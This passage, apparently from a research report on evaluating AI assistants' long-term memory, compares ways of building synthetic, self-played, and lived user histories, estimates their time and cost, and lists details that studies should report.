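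The last option is a synthetic early history followed by a lived final period. For Dorota's assistant, researchers could generate and stream the sessions up to 5 June, then have someone use the assistant for the four weeks to 3 July. The newest records would be the agent's own, with real access times, and the agent would have had a month to revise the older notes. If the store scores recency as *Generative Agents* does, synthetic records left unused during those four weeks would have very low recency scores, whereas a store that searches by similarity alone would not rank them lower for their age.

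A real user can't simply take over Dorota's life, because the assistant would bring up caterers and colleagues the user has never heard of. Researchers could ask the person to play Dorota, generate the early months from an interview about the person's own work, or use self-play for the final stretch. The nearest precedent is Ge and colleagues' simulated month of work on a generated computer, but nobody has tested whether that month makes the generated past a better substitute.

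The assistant can also carry early faults into the final stretch by imitating its earlier records, and the repeated lapses will then count as lived experience. Researchers can look for this by giving one assistant an early history with realistic routine and another an early history without it. If the two still behave differently after four weeks, the final stretch was too short to make up for the early faults. If they behave alike, the early history may matter little for those probes, although both could still differ from an assistant with a fully lived past.

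### What each construction costs

The table shows the estimated time needed to produce one 130-session history. The estimates assume six exchanges per session, one model call for each message, edited transcript or memory update, and ten seconds per call. The generator writes a whole session in one call. The estimates leave out planning, checking, tool calls and the probes.

| History | Model calls | Elapsed time |
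|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, loaded at once | 130 | Minutes, because the calls can run side by side |
| Synthetic, streamed | 260 | About 20 minutes |
| Real logs, edited and streamed | 260 | About 20 minutes, once researchers have the logs |
| Self-played | 1,690 | About 5 hours |
| Synthetic to 5 June, then lived | 360 | Four weeks |
| Lived | 910 | Six months |

Self-play needs the most calls because a model also has to write the user's messages, but those messages are a small part of the cost. Cheng and colleagues report that one user in AMemGym costs about $0.40 to plan and $0.17 to simulate with GPT-4.1, while running GPT-4.1 as the assistant costs about $13. At those prices, 169 self-played histories would cost about $2,300.

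A full agent with tools can cost much more, and the price depends heavily on the model and the memory system. Rathi and colleagues report the total cost of processing three long histories and running 600 tests. GPT-5.6-Luna in an agent called Hermes cost $61 with the built-in memory and $346 with Supermemory. Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code cost between $1,133 and $1,831. At these rates, 169 histories would cost from about $3,500 to $103,000. A six-month study should cost less, because each of those histories covers several years and has 200 tests. Even at the upper end, self-play would probably be cheaper than recruiting 169 people for six months.

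### What a study should report about its history

A reader can't judge a result from a synthetic history without knowing how the researchers made and used it. These details would expose the most likely failures:

- *Which models wrote the user's messages, the agent's turns and the notes.* An apparent effect of long use may come from the agent copying another model's habits.
- *Whether the generator had access to the probes.* Memories written with a test in view can have a much larger effect than a user's ordinary remarks.
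- *How many sessions there are per week, and how many repeat an earlier request.* If routine is missing, the agent will retrieve rare events too often.
- *How the sessions entered the store, in what batches, and with which dates and access times.* A single pass can leave cleaner notes than real use would, and wrong dates can change which records the agent retrieves.
- *Which records the agent retrieved for each probe, with the exact prompt.* The relevant part of the history may never have reached the agent, or the loader may have left stray tags that affected its answers.
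- *Results with an empty store and with an unrelated history of the same length.* The probe may respond to any long text.
- *The number of separate histories, the correlation within them, and the margin chosen in advance.* Thousands of probes on three histories can look like strong evidence of equivalence when they are not.
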